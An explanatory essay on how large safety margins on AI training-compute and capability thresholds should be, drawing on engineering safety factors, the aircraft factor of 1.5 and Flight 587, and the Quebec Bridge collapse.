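# How large safety margins on AI compute and capability thresholds should be

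## What a safety margin is, and what AI thresholds measure

A safety margin is the distance between a limit and the point where harm begins. Engineers, for example, keep a margin between the load they permit on a cable and the load that would snap it. Lawmakers, AI companies and people drafting treaties now set limits on AI too, some on the computation used to train a model and others on what the trained model can do. Each limit leaves some margin before the point where people think the danger starts, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. How large the margin should be depends partly on what the limit measures and partly on what happens to a developer who crosses it.

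### The multiplier and the baseline

A safety factor is the ratio between the load something can bear and the load its users expect it to bear. A steel cable that breaks at 10 tonnes and is rated for 2 has a safety factor of 5. The Washington Administrative Code's *Wire rope slings* rule requires that same factor for wire slings used to lift loads, while the factor for aircraft structures is 1.5. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, distinguishes this ratio from a safety margin in the strict engineering sense, which is a difference, such as the minimum distance between two planes in the air. For AI, the ratio is more useful because training runs differ by powers of ten, so subtracting one from another gives little information.

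Engineers use safety factors for five reasons, which Hansson takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics: loads may be heavier than foreseen, material may be weaker than foreseen, the theory of how the part fails may be imperfect, the part may fail in a way nobody knew about, and people make errors. Statistics can only partly describe the variation in loads and materials. Test data on a material often fit two probability curves equally well, and the curves agree about ordinary specimens but disagree badly about the rare weak ones. The other three reasons concern mistakes in the calculation itself, and it is hard to see how a calculation could correct for the chance that it is wrong. Engineers can use probabilities to size a margin, but Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors are still needed for dangers that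 nobody can give a meaningful probability.

A safety factor is applied to a baseline, the estimated value from which the margin is measured. For the cable, the baseline is the greatest load the user expects to lift. If the user expects 2 tonnes and the cable breaks at 10, the factor is 5. If the crate actually weighs 4 tonnes, the factor is still 5 on paper, but the real factor is 10 / 4 = 2.5. If the crate weighs 10 tonnes, the real factor is 1 and the cable is at its breaking load. People see the multiplier because the rule book prints it, but the baseline is an estimate, possibly an old one, and any error in it changes the real factor.

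Caution can go into the baseline as well. In a common design method that Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe, the engineer multiplies the load S by one factor and divides the resistance R by another, and accepts the design if

S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

S and R are conservative values here, not best guesses. S is typically a value that 95% of loads stay under, and R a strength that 95% of specimens exceed. A factor applied to these values gives much more safety than the same factor applied to averages.

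### Training compute

Most legal limits on AI are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), whereas FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in EU law, would take about 53,000 of these chips a week. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely work at full speed.

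Training compute matters because it roughly tracks how good the model will be. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws. Capability, meaning what the model can do, improves less evenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that a finer measure would show steady progress. They may be right, but this doesn't help someone setting a threshold very much, since the harm in question is often all-or-nothing too.

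Heim and Koessler describe how compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, though each correlation is imperfect. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk but defend its use, largely because it can be known before training begins. A company about to use tens of thousands of chips plans the training run in detail, and the model's design and the amount of training data together determine the compute. The firm that rents out the chips can check the figure afterwards without seeing the model. Capability can't be tested until the model exists, at least in part, and forecasters who try to predict the results disagree widely. Test results are also unreliable, because small changes in the wording of a question can change the answer a lot, a developer can choose flattering tests, and repeated failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability.

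Developers follow pretraining with post-training, which includes further training on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good outputs. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that such enhancements can improve a model by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, while usually using around 1% of the pretraining compute. They recommended counting only pretraining compute, because scaling laws are based on it and because developers modify finished models repeatedly. By contrast, the recital to the EU AI Act also counts compute used for anything that enhances the model before release.

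The advice to count only pretraining compute is outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pretraining compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, and *Beyond Training* (2026) repeats a list of four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a compute threshold. Three of them rework existing models, by fine-tuning a smaller one, reusing components or expanding a model. The fourth uses extra compute when the model is answering, and no threshold regime that *Beyond Training* surveys attaches a duty to that.

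A related problem is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Effective compute is meant to correct for this by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since 2024, a run of 10^25 FLOP today counts as 4 × 10^25 in 2024 terms. But researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to use for calculating efficiency gains, or at what stage of a model's life to measure it. Heim and Koessler therefore advised regulators against using effective compute, though they noted that companies can and do use it internally to decide when to run tests.

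### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers a duty or a ban. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes it as a simple decision rule, in which a regulator compares a quantity with a set value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. The report also notes that any such rule is awkward because it sets a sharp cutoff, while most risks vary continuously.

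A capability threshold is a set level of ability in a model, as measured by tests. Companies use these thresholds in their safety policies, mostly through what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, which require a developer to take certain measures if a model reaches a given capability. For example, if a model could give a novice real help towards a biological weapon, the company might have to guard the model's parameters more closely before going further.

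*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a procedure for setting capability thresholds. The first step is to decide how much risk is acceptable, expressed as a likelihood and severity of harm. This is a risk threshold, and other industries have them. American aviation rules, for example, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. The next step is to map the paths by which an AI model could lead to the harm. The capability threshold is then set at the level of capability where the risk along those paths would exceed the acceptable amount. The paper recommends using risk estimates to inform the decision but not to determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

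Companies have followed this only in part. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and left out how likely it was to do so. This adds an undeclared margin, because a threshold that ignores likelihood will tend to be lower than it needs to be. The size of a company's margin can also be hard to work out. OpenAI, for example, describes severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds no explicit link between that description and OpenAI's capability thresholds, so an outsider cannot tell how far the thresholds are from the harm.

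### The margin of an AI limit

Call the danger point the true amount of compute at which the harm in question becomes possible. The margin of a compute threshold is then

M = danger point / limit

If models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, a limit of 10^25 FLOP has a margin of M = 10. At M = 1 the limit is at the danger point, and below 1 a developer can build a dangerous model without reaching the limit. The formula is harder to apply to capability thresholds. Compute has a true zero and equal units, so one training run can use ten times as much as another, but a model that scores 80 on a biology test isn't meaningfully twice as close to danger as one that scores 40. Quantifying a capability margin requires first converting capability into another measure, usually effective compute.

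Nobody knows the danger point, so whoever sets the limit has to start from some other value. Writers use two such values and do not always make clear which one they mean.

One is an estimate of the danger point itself, which is what the procedure of Koessler and colleagues yields for capabilities. If a regulator estimates the danger point in FLOP and divides by a chosen multiplier k, the real margin is

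M = k × (true danger point / estimated danger point)

This is the crate again. A regulator who picks k = 10 and overestimates the danger point tenfold has no margin at all.

The other baseline is the strongest model that people have so far judged harmless. Toxicologists have used this approach for decades. As Clausen and Cantwell explain, they take the highest dose that produced no observed harm in animals and divide it by several safety factors. These are commonly 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for sensitive people, with more if the studies were short or the data thin. A dose of 50 milligrams that did no harm to mice might thus become a reference dose of 0.5 milligrams for humans. This approach avoids having to estimate where harm begins. If the tested value is in fact harmless, the danger point lies above it, and dividing that value by k gives a limit with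 a margin of at least k. The actual margin may be far larger, which would make the limit stricter than necessary without anyone knowing.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reason in this second way in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous capabilities, so they propose forbidding training above 10^24 FLOP. That is a little below models already in use, of which they name DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). If those two are harmless, the margin was at least a factor of 4 or 5 when they wrote. Heim and Koessler (2024) also place their options relative to existing models. They describe a threshold one order of magnitude below the frontier as giving a large "margin of safety", but also catching many models that would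 turn out to be harmless. A threshold above the frontier, such as the 10^26 in the American executive order of 2023, guaranteed no margin of this kind when it appeared, because no model known to be harmless had been that large.

Toxicology assumes that a smaller dose is never more harmful than a larger one, which only partly holds for AI. Something similar is plausible for compute if training methods stay fixed. But methods improve, and Scher and colleagues accept that future models trained at their limit will be more capable, perhaps much more so, than today's models of that size. As methods improve, the danger point falls while the limit stays where it is, so once methods are ten times as efficient, a margin of 10 has shrunk to 1. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a buffer of about an order of magnitude for future progress in post-training alone.

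The verdict has also become harder to give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that the models had crossed their capability thresholds. Such a model cannot serve as a baseline of the second kind, so the baseline has to be an older, weaker model that the tests did clear.

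### Limits that trigger tests and limits that forbid

A safety margin that is sensible when a threshold triggers notification and testing can be very harmful when the threshold triggers a ban. Suppose a regulator lowers a compute threshold and ten more training runs a year fall above it. If developers above the threshold must notify the government and test their models, the change adds ten notifications and ten rounds of testing a year. If the threshold is a ban, nobody gets to use those ten models.

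Heim and Koessler base their account on this difference. They argue that a compute threshold should be an "initial filter" that identifies models that deserve a closer look, and that safeguards should be chosen using better but slower measures. They point to other fields that use such filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, fully assesses a contaminant only after its concentration passes a certain level. Koessler and colleagues similarly propose using compute thresholds for filtering and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, up to and including a pause in development. They consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for a decision once the estimates are good enough.

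A filter can have a wide margin because its mistakes are reversible. Under the EU AI Act, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP may still show that it poses no systemic risk. A filter also needs some margin, because a trigger set at the danger point would go off too late to leave time for testing and preparing safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, warns that some safeguards need considerable lead time.

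With a ban, it is much harder to discover that the threshold is too low, because nobody may train the models that would show it. This is one reason to accept Heim and Koessler's rule that, other things being equal, a stricter requirement calls for a higher threshold and hence a smaller margin. Scher and colleagues would answer that other things are not equal, because they fear human extinction and would give up a great many useful models to reduce that risk. Disagreement over bans is mostly about how severe and how likely the harm would be, and only secondarily about engineering caution.

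The figures in proposals reflect both pressures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Whatever the true danger point may be, the safety margins of these bans differ by a factor of up to a thousand. Three of the four also set a lower threshold, above which developers would need a licence or submit to monitoring. In all three, this threshold is a hundredth of the ban level, to the nearest power of ten.

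### Where the comparison with engineering is weak

The wire sling has a safety factor of 5 even though a great deal is known about it. Its breaking strength comes from tests on rope. Under the Washington rule, someone must load each leg of a mechanically spliced sling to at least twice its rating before its first use, and a qualified person must inspect the sling every day or shift it is used. An ordinary sling must be taken out of service if it has ten broken wires within one turn of the strands, a limit set by people who had seen slings wear out.

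No one has measured the danger point of an AI model in this way. Engineers can pull a cable until it breaks, but deliberately testing a model to failure would be unacceptable if it could help cause a mass-casualty attack. Evaluators instead test component skills and rely on expert guesses for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts aviation, where regulators base acceptable failure rates on data and on failure modes they understand, with frontier AI, which has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways. The uncertainty about AI therefore falls almost entirely under two of Hansson's reasons for a safety factor, errors of theory and unknown mechanisms, where statistics help least. This supports a large multiplier but doesn't establish how large it should be.

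The danger point also depends on things outside the model. Heim and Koessler mention the number and skill of people who want to misuse it, whether an ability helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society has prepared. A country that has patched its hospital computers can tolerate a model that is better at hacking than a country that has not. These conditions can raise or lower the danger point over time, so a regulator who wants a fixed margin has to keep re-estimating it.

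## The aircraft safety factor of 1.5 and the loss of Flight 587

Aircraft very rarely break up in the air, even though their safety factor is only 1.5. Engineers can use such a low factor because they know the materials, the manufacture and most of the loads well, so the baseline is usually good. In November 2001, Flight 587 lost its tail fin over New York because a pilot produced a load that the baseline did not include.

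### Limit load and ultimate load

Under American rules for large aircraft, limit load is the greatest load the aircraft should meet in service, and ultimate load is limit load multiplied by a safety factor, normally 1.5. Engineers calculate limit load from a list of prescribed situations, such as a side gust of a given strength, an engine failure or a sudden movement of a control. For each part of the airframe, they use the situation that produces the greatest load. An engineer from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, testified that an aircraft should meet limit load once in its life and never meet ultimate load.

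Up to limit load, the structure may flex but must not suffer harmful permanent bending. At ultimate load, it may bend permanently but must hold for at least three seconds.

The fin design that failed in 2001 had passed such a test, according to *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report. In 1986 Airbus tested the fin of an A310 in a laboratory. The A300-600, the model later lost, has a structurally identical fin with slightly lower design loads. Heat and moisture can weaken the composite material, so the engineers first kept the fin in a hot, humid chamber for three weeks, until it averaged about 70 °C and had gained 1.2% in weight from moisture. It carried limit load without permanent deformation and ultimate load for three seconds. The engineers then increased the load until one of the lugs joining the fin to the fuselage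 broke at about twice limit load, which was about a third more than the rules required the fin to withstand.

### Where 1.5 came from

The factor of 1.5 did not come from a calculation. According to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, designers in the early 1920s used a nominal factor of 2.0, and design loads varied by type of aircraft. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. By then, aircraft with an implied factor of about 1.5 were already flying safely, and a single figure let the Air Corps hold every type to the same standard.

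The factor of 1.5 does not seem to come from the properties of aluminium, though many engineers have heard that it is the ratio between the stress that breaks the metal and the stress that permanently bends it. The story sounds plausible because the ratio was 1.55 for the alloy in question, 24ST sheet, but the Air Corps had chosen 1.5 for tails before it began using that alloy. The ratios for other materials of the period ran from 1.25 for spruce in compression to 1.85 for another aluminium sheet.

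Muller and Schmid, who wrote a history of the factor for the US Air Force, noticed that engineers tend to criticize it as inefficient but avoid any change that might weaken confidence in future designs. Lowering the factor would also save less weight than one might expect. Zipay and colleagues use a formula, based on aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight varies with the safety factor F as F^0.604. Under this formula, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would save about 4% of the structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 would save about 10%.

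They set this against a deliberately simple model of the risk. Suppose that loads follow a bell curve, that limit load lies n standard deviations out, and that every airframe breaks at exactly ultimate load. Then the chance that a given load event breaks the structure is

P = 1 − Φ(F × n)

where Φ(x) is the share of the curve that lies below x standard deviations. With limit load at n = 3, a factor of 1.5 gives about 3.4 failures per million load events, and a factor of 1.4 gives about 13. A 4% saving in weight would thus make failure roughly four times as likely. Real structures are more complicated, as the three engineers acknowledge, but the model does show why few people have thought the saving worthwhile for airliners.

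### Spacecraft factors and what a low factor depends on

Spacecraft designers did accept 1.4, which is the minimum for metal structures in NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022). A project may go lower only with an engineering risk assessment to justify it. The figure came from a study for the booster of the X-20 Dyna-Soar, a planned military spaceplane. Engineers wanted to save weight, but they paired the 1.4 with a yield factor of 1.1, which required the booster to carry 1.1 times limit load without bending permanently. NASA's later programmes kept the 1.4 but accepted a yield factor of 1.0.

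NASA compensated by controlling the loads. According to Zipay and colleagues, it updated the ascent software on launch day to suit the conditions, restricted how a returning craft could fly, and checked its structural models with flight instruments. When a panel of NASA engineers wrote a common standard in the 1990s, the specialists in crewed craft and those in robotic craft agreed on 1.4, because a lower factor would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk. Muller and Schmid's Air Force history gives a factor of 1.25 for missiles.

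Engineers generally used higher factors for structures they had not tested. The untested metal parts of the Hubble telescope had a factor of 2.0, and the Skylab space station's launch shroud had 3.0. Over time some engineers came to treat a factor of 2.0 as permission to skip testing, which Zipay and colleagues call unacceptable. A high factor can't make a design safe if its engineers misunderstood how it carries load. NASA claimed a factor of three for the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, but the seals failed.

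The same NASA engineers say the factor covers only accidental loads above limit load, the extra bending these cause, and parts that are thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover faulty analysis, poor design, weak material or workshop mistakes, and they regard it as luck if a factor of 1.5 saves an aircraft with a misdrilled hole. Hansson's five reasons for a safety factor, by contrast, include weak material, errors of theory and human error. Both accounts can be right, because Hansson describes what a factor may end up absorbing, while the engineers describe what a designer is entitled to count on.

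Other controls therefore have to deal with those problems. Engineers take the strength of an alloy from statistics on test specimens, inspectors check that the aircraft was built to the drawings, and mechanics inspect it after an unusually heavy load. The 1.5 safety factor helps too. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces as high as 5g, and survived. But thunderstorms have broken up several airliners, so even a kind of load the designers considered can be far worse than they assumed.

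### Flight 587

American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, left New York for Santo Domingo on 12 November 2001 with 260 people aboard. Shortly after take-off it met ordinary turbulence in the wake of a Boeing 747. In the NTSB's simulation, the wake alone tilted the aircraft by about 10 degrees and pushed it less than 2.5 degrees sideways to the airflow. The first officer, who was flying, responded by repeatedly pressing the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other. About seven seconds after he began, the fin broke off. Everyone aboard and five people on the ground died.

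No instrument measured the load on the fin, so the investigators had to estimate it. The flight recorder did not directly record the angle of the rudder or of the airflow, so they reconstructed both from other data and had Airbus compute the air pressure under their direction. They estimated that the force bending the fin at its base was between 1.83 and 2.14 times limit load, or 22% to 43% above ultimate load. They also loaded three attachment lugs of the same kind until each failed or was seriously damaged, which happened at about twice the limit force. The wreckage had no fatigue cracks or earlier damage that could explain the break. The NTSB concluded that the fin had performed in line with its design and certification.

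The weak point was the load case, the manoeuvre used to calculate the loads the aircraft must withstand. For the rudder, under the rules, engineers had to assume that a pilot in straight flight suddenly pushes one pedal as far as it will go and holds it. The aircraft swings to typically 1.5 or 1.6 times the angle at which it will eventually settle, then swings back. Once it has settled, the pilot returns the rudder to neutral, and the prescribed manoeuvre ends. While the pilot holds the pedal, the force from the rudder partly cancels the force from the sideways airflow. If the pilot instead reverses the rudder at the peak of the swing, the two forces add up, and the aircraft swings further the other way. Repeated reversals at the right rhythm make each swing bigger.

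An FAA engineer told the public hearing that such a manoeuvre would exceed the required loads, but that nothing since 1953 had suggested the list of load cases was inadequate. The second claim was too generous, because pilots had already overloaded two Airbus fins by reversing the rudder. After the second event, an internal Airbus memorandum noted that the fin might have reached ultimate load. The airline inspected the aircraft, reported no damage to the fin and kept the aircraft in service. In 2002 inspectors found hidden damage at one of the fin's attachments.

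The FAA's *Yaw Maneuver Conditions* (2022), the rule that eventually changed the load case, lists five notable events in which pilots reversed the rudder:

| Event | Peak fin load ÷ limit load | Fin |
|---|---|---|
| Interflug, Moscow, 1991 | 1.55 | held |
| American Airlines 903, Florida, 1997 | 1.53 recorded | held |
| American Airlines 587, New York, 2001 | 1.83 to 2.14 | broke off |
| Provincial Airlines, Newfoundland, 2005 | below 1 | held |
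| Air Canada 190, Washington State, 2008 | 1.29 | held |

In four of the five events the load exceeded limit load, and in three of those it also exceeded 1.5 times limit load. The required factor was enough for the Air Canada flight. According to the FAA, the Interflug and Flight 903 fins survived only because they were stronger than the standard required. These are the cases that came to investigators' attention, so they are weak evidence of how often a factor of 1.5 is enough. They show, however, that ten years before Flight 587, rudder reversals could already use up the whole factor.

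Pilots thought the aircraft could withstand a series of rudder movements whose effects the engineers had never calculated. Every airliner has a design manoeuvring speed, below which it can withstand one full movement of one control, but an FAA handbook told pilots that any combination of control movements should be safe below this speed. An American Airlines manager told the NTSB that most of the company's pilots believed the aircraft could take a right, left and right rudder input at such speeds.

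The NTSB found that the first officer's unnecessary and excessive pedal inputs caused the loads that broke the fin. It also blamed the A300-600's rudder system, in which light pressure and a short movement of the pedals produced full rudder at high speed, and American Airlines' training, which had encouraged pilots to use the rudder to level the wings. Two Board members objected to listing the rudder system ahead of the training. They said the design had caused no trouble in about 16 million hours of testing and operation, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the events of 1991 and 1997.

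### What the regulators changed

The NTSB asked for better training, clearer guidance on manoeuvring speed, limits on rudder pedal sensitivity, and a review of possible changes to the two Airbus models. It did not recommend a higher safety factor.

Training alone proved insufficient. The FAA learned from an international survey it sponsored in 2006 that pilots used the rudder more than its experts had thought, and that many did not know to avoid reversals even after specific training. According to AIN's trade-press article *FAA Proposal Address Rudder Reversal Load Concerns* (2018), European regulators began imposing special conditions on new designs in 2016. They adopted a permanent rule in 2018, and the FAA followed in November 2022, 21 years after the accident.

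The American rule adds a load case. Manufacturers must now show that an aircraft can withstand one full push on a rudder pedal, followed by three full reversals, each at the peak of the swing, and then a return to neutral. The manufacturers Airbus and Textron asked for a single reversal, arguing that the accident was unusual and that a harsher case might add weight. The FAA kept three because manufacturers' own data showed that the load was still rising after the first reversal but hardly rose after the third. It also rejected an Airbus proposal to let manufacturers comply by installing a pilot warning, since a startled pilot may not react to one.

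The FAA kept the factor of 1.5 but did not apply it to the new case. Because repeated reversals are so rare, it treats the calculated load as an ultimate load, with no further multiplier. Permanent bending is acceptable as long as the aircraft can keep flying and land safely. The FAA therefore requires no reserve for a real manoeuvre worse than the calculated one, and relies heavily on its finding that the load levels off after three reversals.

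Correcting the load case was also much less of a burden than raising the safety factor would have been. A general factor of 2.14, the top of the estimated range for Flight 587, would make the structure of every aircraft about 24% heavier under the weight formula of Zipay and colleagues. That figure is rough because the formula comes from old aluminium aircraft. The new load case requires no such increase. On aircraft with electronic controls, manufacturers can usually comply by changing software, which adds no weight. For business jets without electronic controls, AIN reported that the FAA estimated a cost of about $235,000 per aircraft. The American rule covers only new designs with powered rudders and some modified ones, so it does not by itself strengthen the existing fleet.

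A multiplier does not reliably cover a situation left out of the baseline. The bell-curve model assumes that every load comes from the same curve, but the load the first officer caused did not. If one flight in ten million involves a manoeuvre that produces twice the limit load, and the structure breaks at exactly ultimate load, at least one flight in ten million will end in structural failure, whether the factor is 1.4 or 1.5. A factor above 2 would prevent it, but an engineer who has never considered the manoeuvre has no reason to choose 2 over 1.5, or to think 2 is enough. The designers of the Quebec Bridge also started from too small a load, because they underestimated the weight of the bridge itself.

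An AI limit has the same weakness if the regulator estimates the danger point from pretraining alone, because a multiplier on that estimate doesn't account for what developers can add in post-training.

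## The Quebec Bridge and the weight that was not recalculated

The half-built Quebec Bridge fell into the St Lawrence River on 29 August 1907 and killed 75 of the 86 men working on it. Nearly all of the load that broke it was its own weight. The engineers had underestimated the weight of the complete bridge by more than 11 million pounds. Unlike the rare manoeuvre missing from the baseline on Flight 587, the missing weight at Quebec was always present and grew as the crew added steel.

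### Dead load

A bridge's dead load is its own weight, and its live load is what it carries, such as trains. On a short bridge, trains cause much of the stress, but on the Quebec Bridge dead load produced about two-thirds of the stress in the main members. An error in the dead load affects every member, because each one holds up the members beyond it, and those beside the piers hold up almost everything.

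Engineers can't know a bridge's dead load (its own weight) when they start designing, because it depends on how thick the members are, and that depends on the load. So they guess a weight, size the members for it, calculate from the drawings what those members would weigh, and start again if the result is heavier than the guess. Adding 10% more steel to a member with 10% too much stress isn't enough, because the bridge has to carry the extra steel too.

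A longer span makes this worse because the bending caused by a simple beam's own weight grows with the square of the span, even if its weight per foot stays the same. Going from 1,600 to 1,800 feet adds 12.5% to the length but 27% to the bending, before any parts are thickened to withstand it.

Engineers often skip the second round of calculation on ordinary bridges because they have built enough similar ones to guess well. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) accepts this as normal practice, but not for a bridge with no precedent. The contract specification also required the dead load used in the calculations to be at least the actual weight of the finished bridge.

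### A longer span and higher stresses

The Quebec Bridge Company had very little money. By June 1899 it had raised about $50,000 in share subscriptions, while the best offer for the steelwork, from the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania, was about $2.4 million. Its consulting engineer was Theodore Cooper, one of the most respected bridge engineers in America. In May 1900 Cooper advised lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. The piers could then stand in shallower water, where they would take a year less to build and face less danger from ice, and he thought this would make it easier to raise money. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* mentions speculation that he also wanted the record for the longest span, which the Forth Bridge in Scotland held with spans of 1,710 feet.

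Cooper estimated the extra cost at only $200,000, provided he could change the specification. The main change was to allow higher unit stress in the steel, meaning more force on each square inch of a member's cross-section. Cooper allowed about 21,000 pounds per square inch in ordinary use and 24,000 in extreme conditions. R. C. Douglas, the government's bridge engineer, objected to the high stresses in July 1903. His department sided with Cooper, and Douglas had no further authority over the bridge.

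The Royal Commission's *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), which continues the report, describes the ordinary working stresses as unprecedented, as far as the commissioners knew. They had some sympathy with Cooper's reasoning that allowing higher stresses lets the steel be thinner, which greatly reduces the weight a very long span has to hold up. But they doubted whether anyone knew what stress was safe.

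Small test pieces of this steel broke at around 60,000 pounds per square inch when pulled. Measured against that, a limit of 24,000 has a safety factor of 2.5. But the members that failed were in compression, and a long member under compression buckles well before the steel itself gives out. The Royal Commission gathered 176 American tests on full-sized columns, the largest of which had less than a twentieth of the cross-section of Quebec's biggest members. From these the commissioners concluded that the Quebec members could not be relied on beyond 32,000. The factor under extreme conditions was therefore

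32,000 / 24,000 = 1.33

They thought no great public structure should have a factor below 2 on this measure. So the design had a thin margin even if the weight was right.

### The estimate and the real weight

For three years after Cooper lengthened the span, almost no design work was done because nobody knew who would pay. In 1903 the Canadian government agreed to guarantee the company's bonds and told Phoenix it wanted the bridge ready for Quebec's tercentenary in 1908. Phoenix hurried, and its designing engineer, P. L. Szlapka, sized the members from an assumed weight and sent drawings to the workshops as soon as Cooper approved them.

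| Figure for the weight of steel | Million pounds |
|---|---|
| Phoenix's tender for the 1,600-foot span, 1899 | about 51 |
| Szlapka's upper estimate for the 1,800-foot span, April 1904 | 62.7 |
| Calculated from the finished drawings | 73.3 |
| Actual weight | 74.1 |

In the Royal Commission's figures, Szlapka's 1904 weight estimate was about 22% above the tender, so he had allowed for a heavier bridge. This suggests that Engineers Ireland oversimplifies when it says Phoenix calculated the weight for the old span and never updated it. The actual bridge was still 18% heavier than Szlapka's estimate. He did not recalculate the weight from his own drawings, which turned out to be accurate to about 1%, so doing so would have exposed the error at once.

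Cooper asked Szlapka whether his staff had estimated the weight carefully, then added up the loads Szlapka had given for each joint and confirmed that they covered the estimated total. This showed only that Phoenix's figures agreed with each other. The later inquiry found that the company's stress calculations were careful and accurate, apart from the weight they were based on.

Because dead load accounted for about two-thirds of the stress, an 18% error in weight should raise the total stress by roughly 12%. The commissioners' own figure for the main members near the piers was "fully 10 per cent". With 10% more stress, the factor under extreme conditions becomes

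32,000 / (24,000 × 1.10) = 1.21

Even this may be generous, because the commissioners suspected that the plates in the compression members would begin to deform permanently at not much above 27,000 pounds per square inch, and the corrected stress is 26,400.

### How the engineers found the error and accepted it

By early 1905 Phoenix had nearly finished the drawings for the anchor arm, the part of the bridge between the main pier and the shore. According to the Royal Commission, the engineers could then have calculated its weight to within about 2%. The workshops had made only a small part of the steel, and the crew had put up none of it.

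Nobody recalculated the weight. Cooper learned of the error a year later, from an inspector's materials report dated 1 February 1906. By then the workshops had made the whole anchor arm, the tower over the pier and part of the arm reaching out over the river, and six of the anchor arm's ten sections were standing. Cooper estimated that stresses would be 7 to 10% higher than planned. He saw no remedy, judged that the bridge was still safe and let the work go on.

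Cooper had already accepted a stress above his own limit once. In August 1904, still using the low weight, he calculated the stresses in the anchor arm under a severe combination of loads. The stress in the lower members was 26,500 pounds per square inch, above the 24,000 he was testing for, and he wrote to Szlapka that this was all right. Another 10% would have raised it to about 29,000.

After the collapse, the engineer C. C. Schneider reviewed the design for the government and calculated the stresses that the finished bridge would have had to bear. In the anchor arm's main upper and lower members, he found stresses 11 to 20% above what the specification permitted. The Royal Commission printed his findings in the same volume. His percentages are higher than Cooper's partly because he compared the stresses with the permitted values, while Cooper compared them with the stresses Phoenix had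 calculated earlier.

The commissioners did not blame all this on a wish to save money. Phoenix was selling the steel by the pound and would have earned more from a heavier bridge. Lack of money had caused harm earlier, because the engineers lost three years in which they could have studied the design, and they overlooked the weight in the rush that followed. By 1906 the government guarantee was in place, and the difficulty was that steel was already standing over the river bank.

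### The lattice and the collapse

The bridge failed at its lower chords, the long steel pieces along the bottom. The weight of the arm over the river squeezed them hard near the main pier. Each was about 57 feet long and consisted of four upright ribs side by side, each about four and a half feet deep. A lattice of diagonal bars, riveted across the top and bottom, held the ribs together.

A thin rib under pressure tends to bow sideways, as a ruler does when someone presses its ends together. The lattice prevents this by holding the rib at many points along its length, so that it behaves like a row of short columns. It also has to pass force from one rib to another whenever the load does not run exactly along the chord. For a load P at a small angle θ to the chord, measured in radians, the sideways force on the lattice is

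S = P × θ

The heaviest chords had a cross-section of about 780 square inches. At 18,000 pounds per square inch, such a chord carries about 14 million pounds. If the load is out of line by one part in a hundred, the lattice meant to keep the chord straight has to resist 140,000 pounds. As the chord bends, the load moves further out of line and the force on the lattice increases.

Engineers had no agreed way of deciding how strong a lattice should be. The Royal Commission applied the published methods to one of the failed chords and got answers from 0.75 to 7.04 square inches of steel for each bar. Szlapka had used 1.15. For its size, the chord had less lattice than the chords of the earlier great cantilever bridges. Phoenix also used the same lattice throughout the anchor arm, though the chords near the pier had more than twice as much steel as those at the far end. Phoenix owned the world's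 most powerful compression-testing machine but never used it to test a chord before the collapse.

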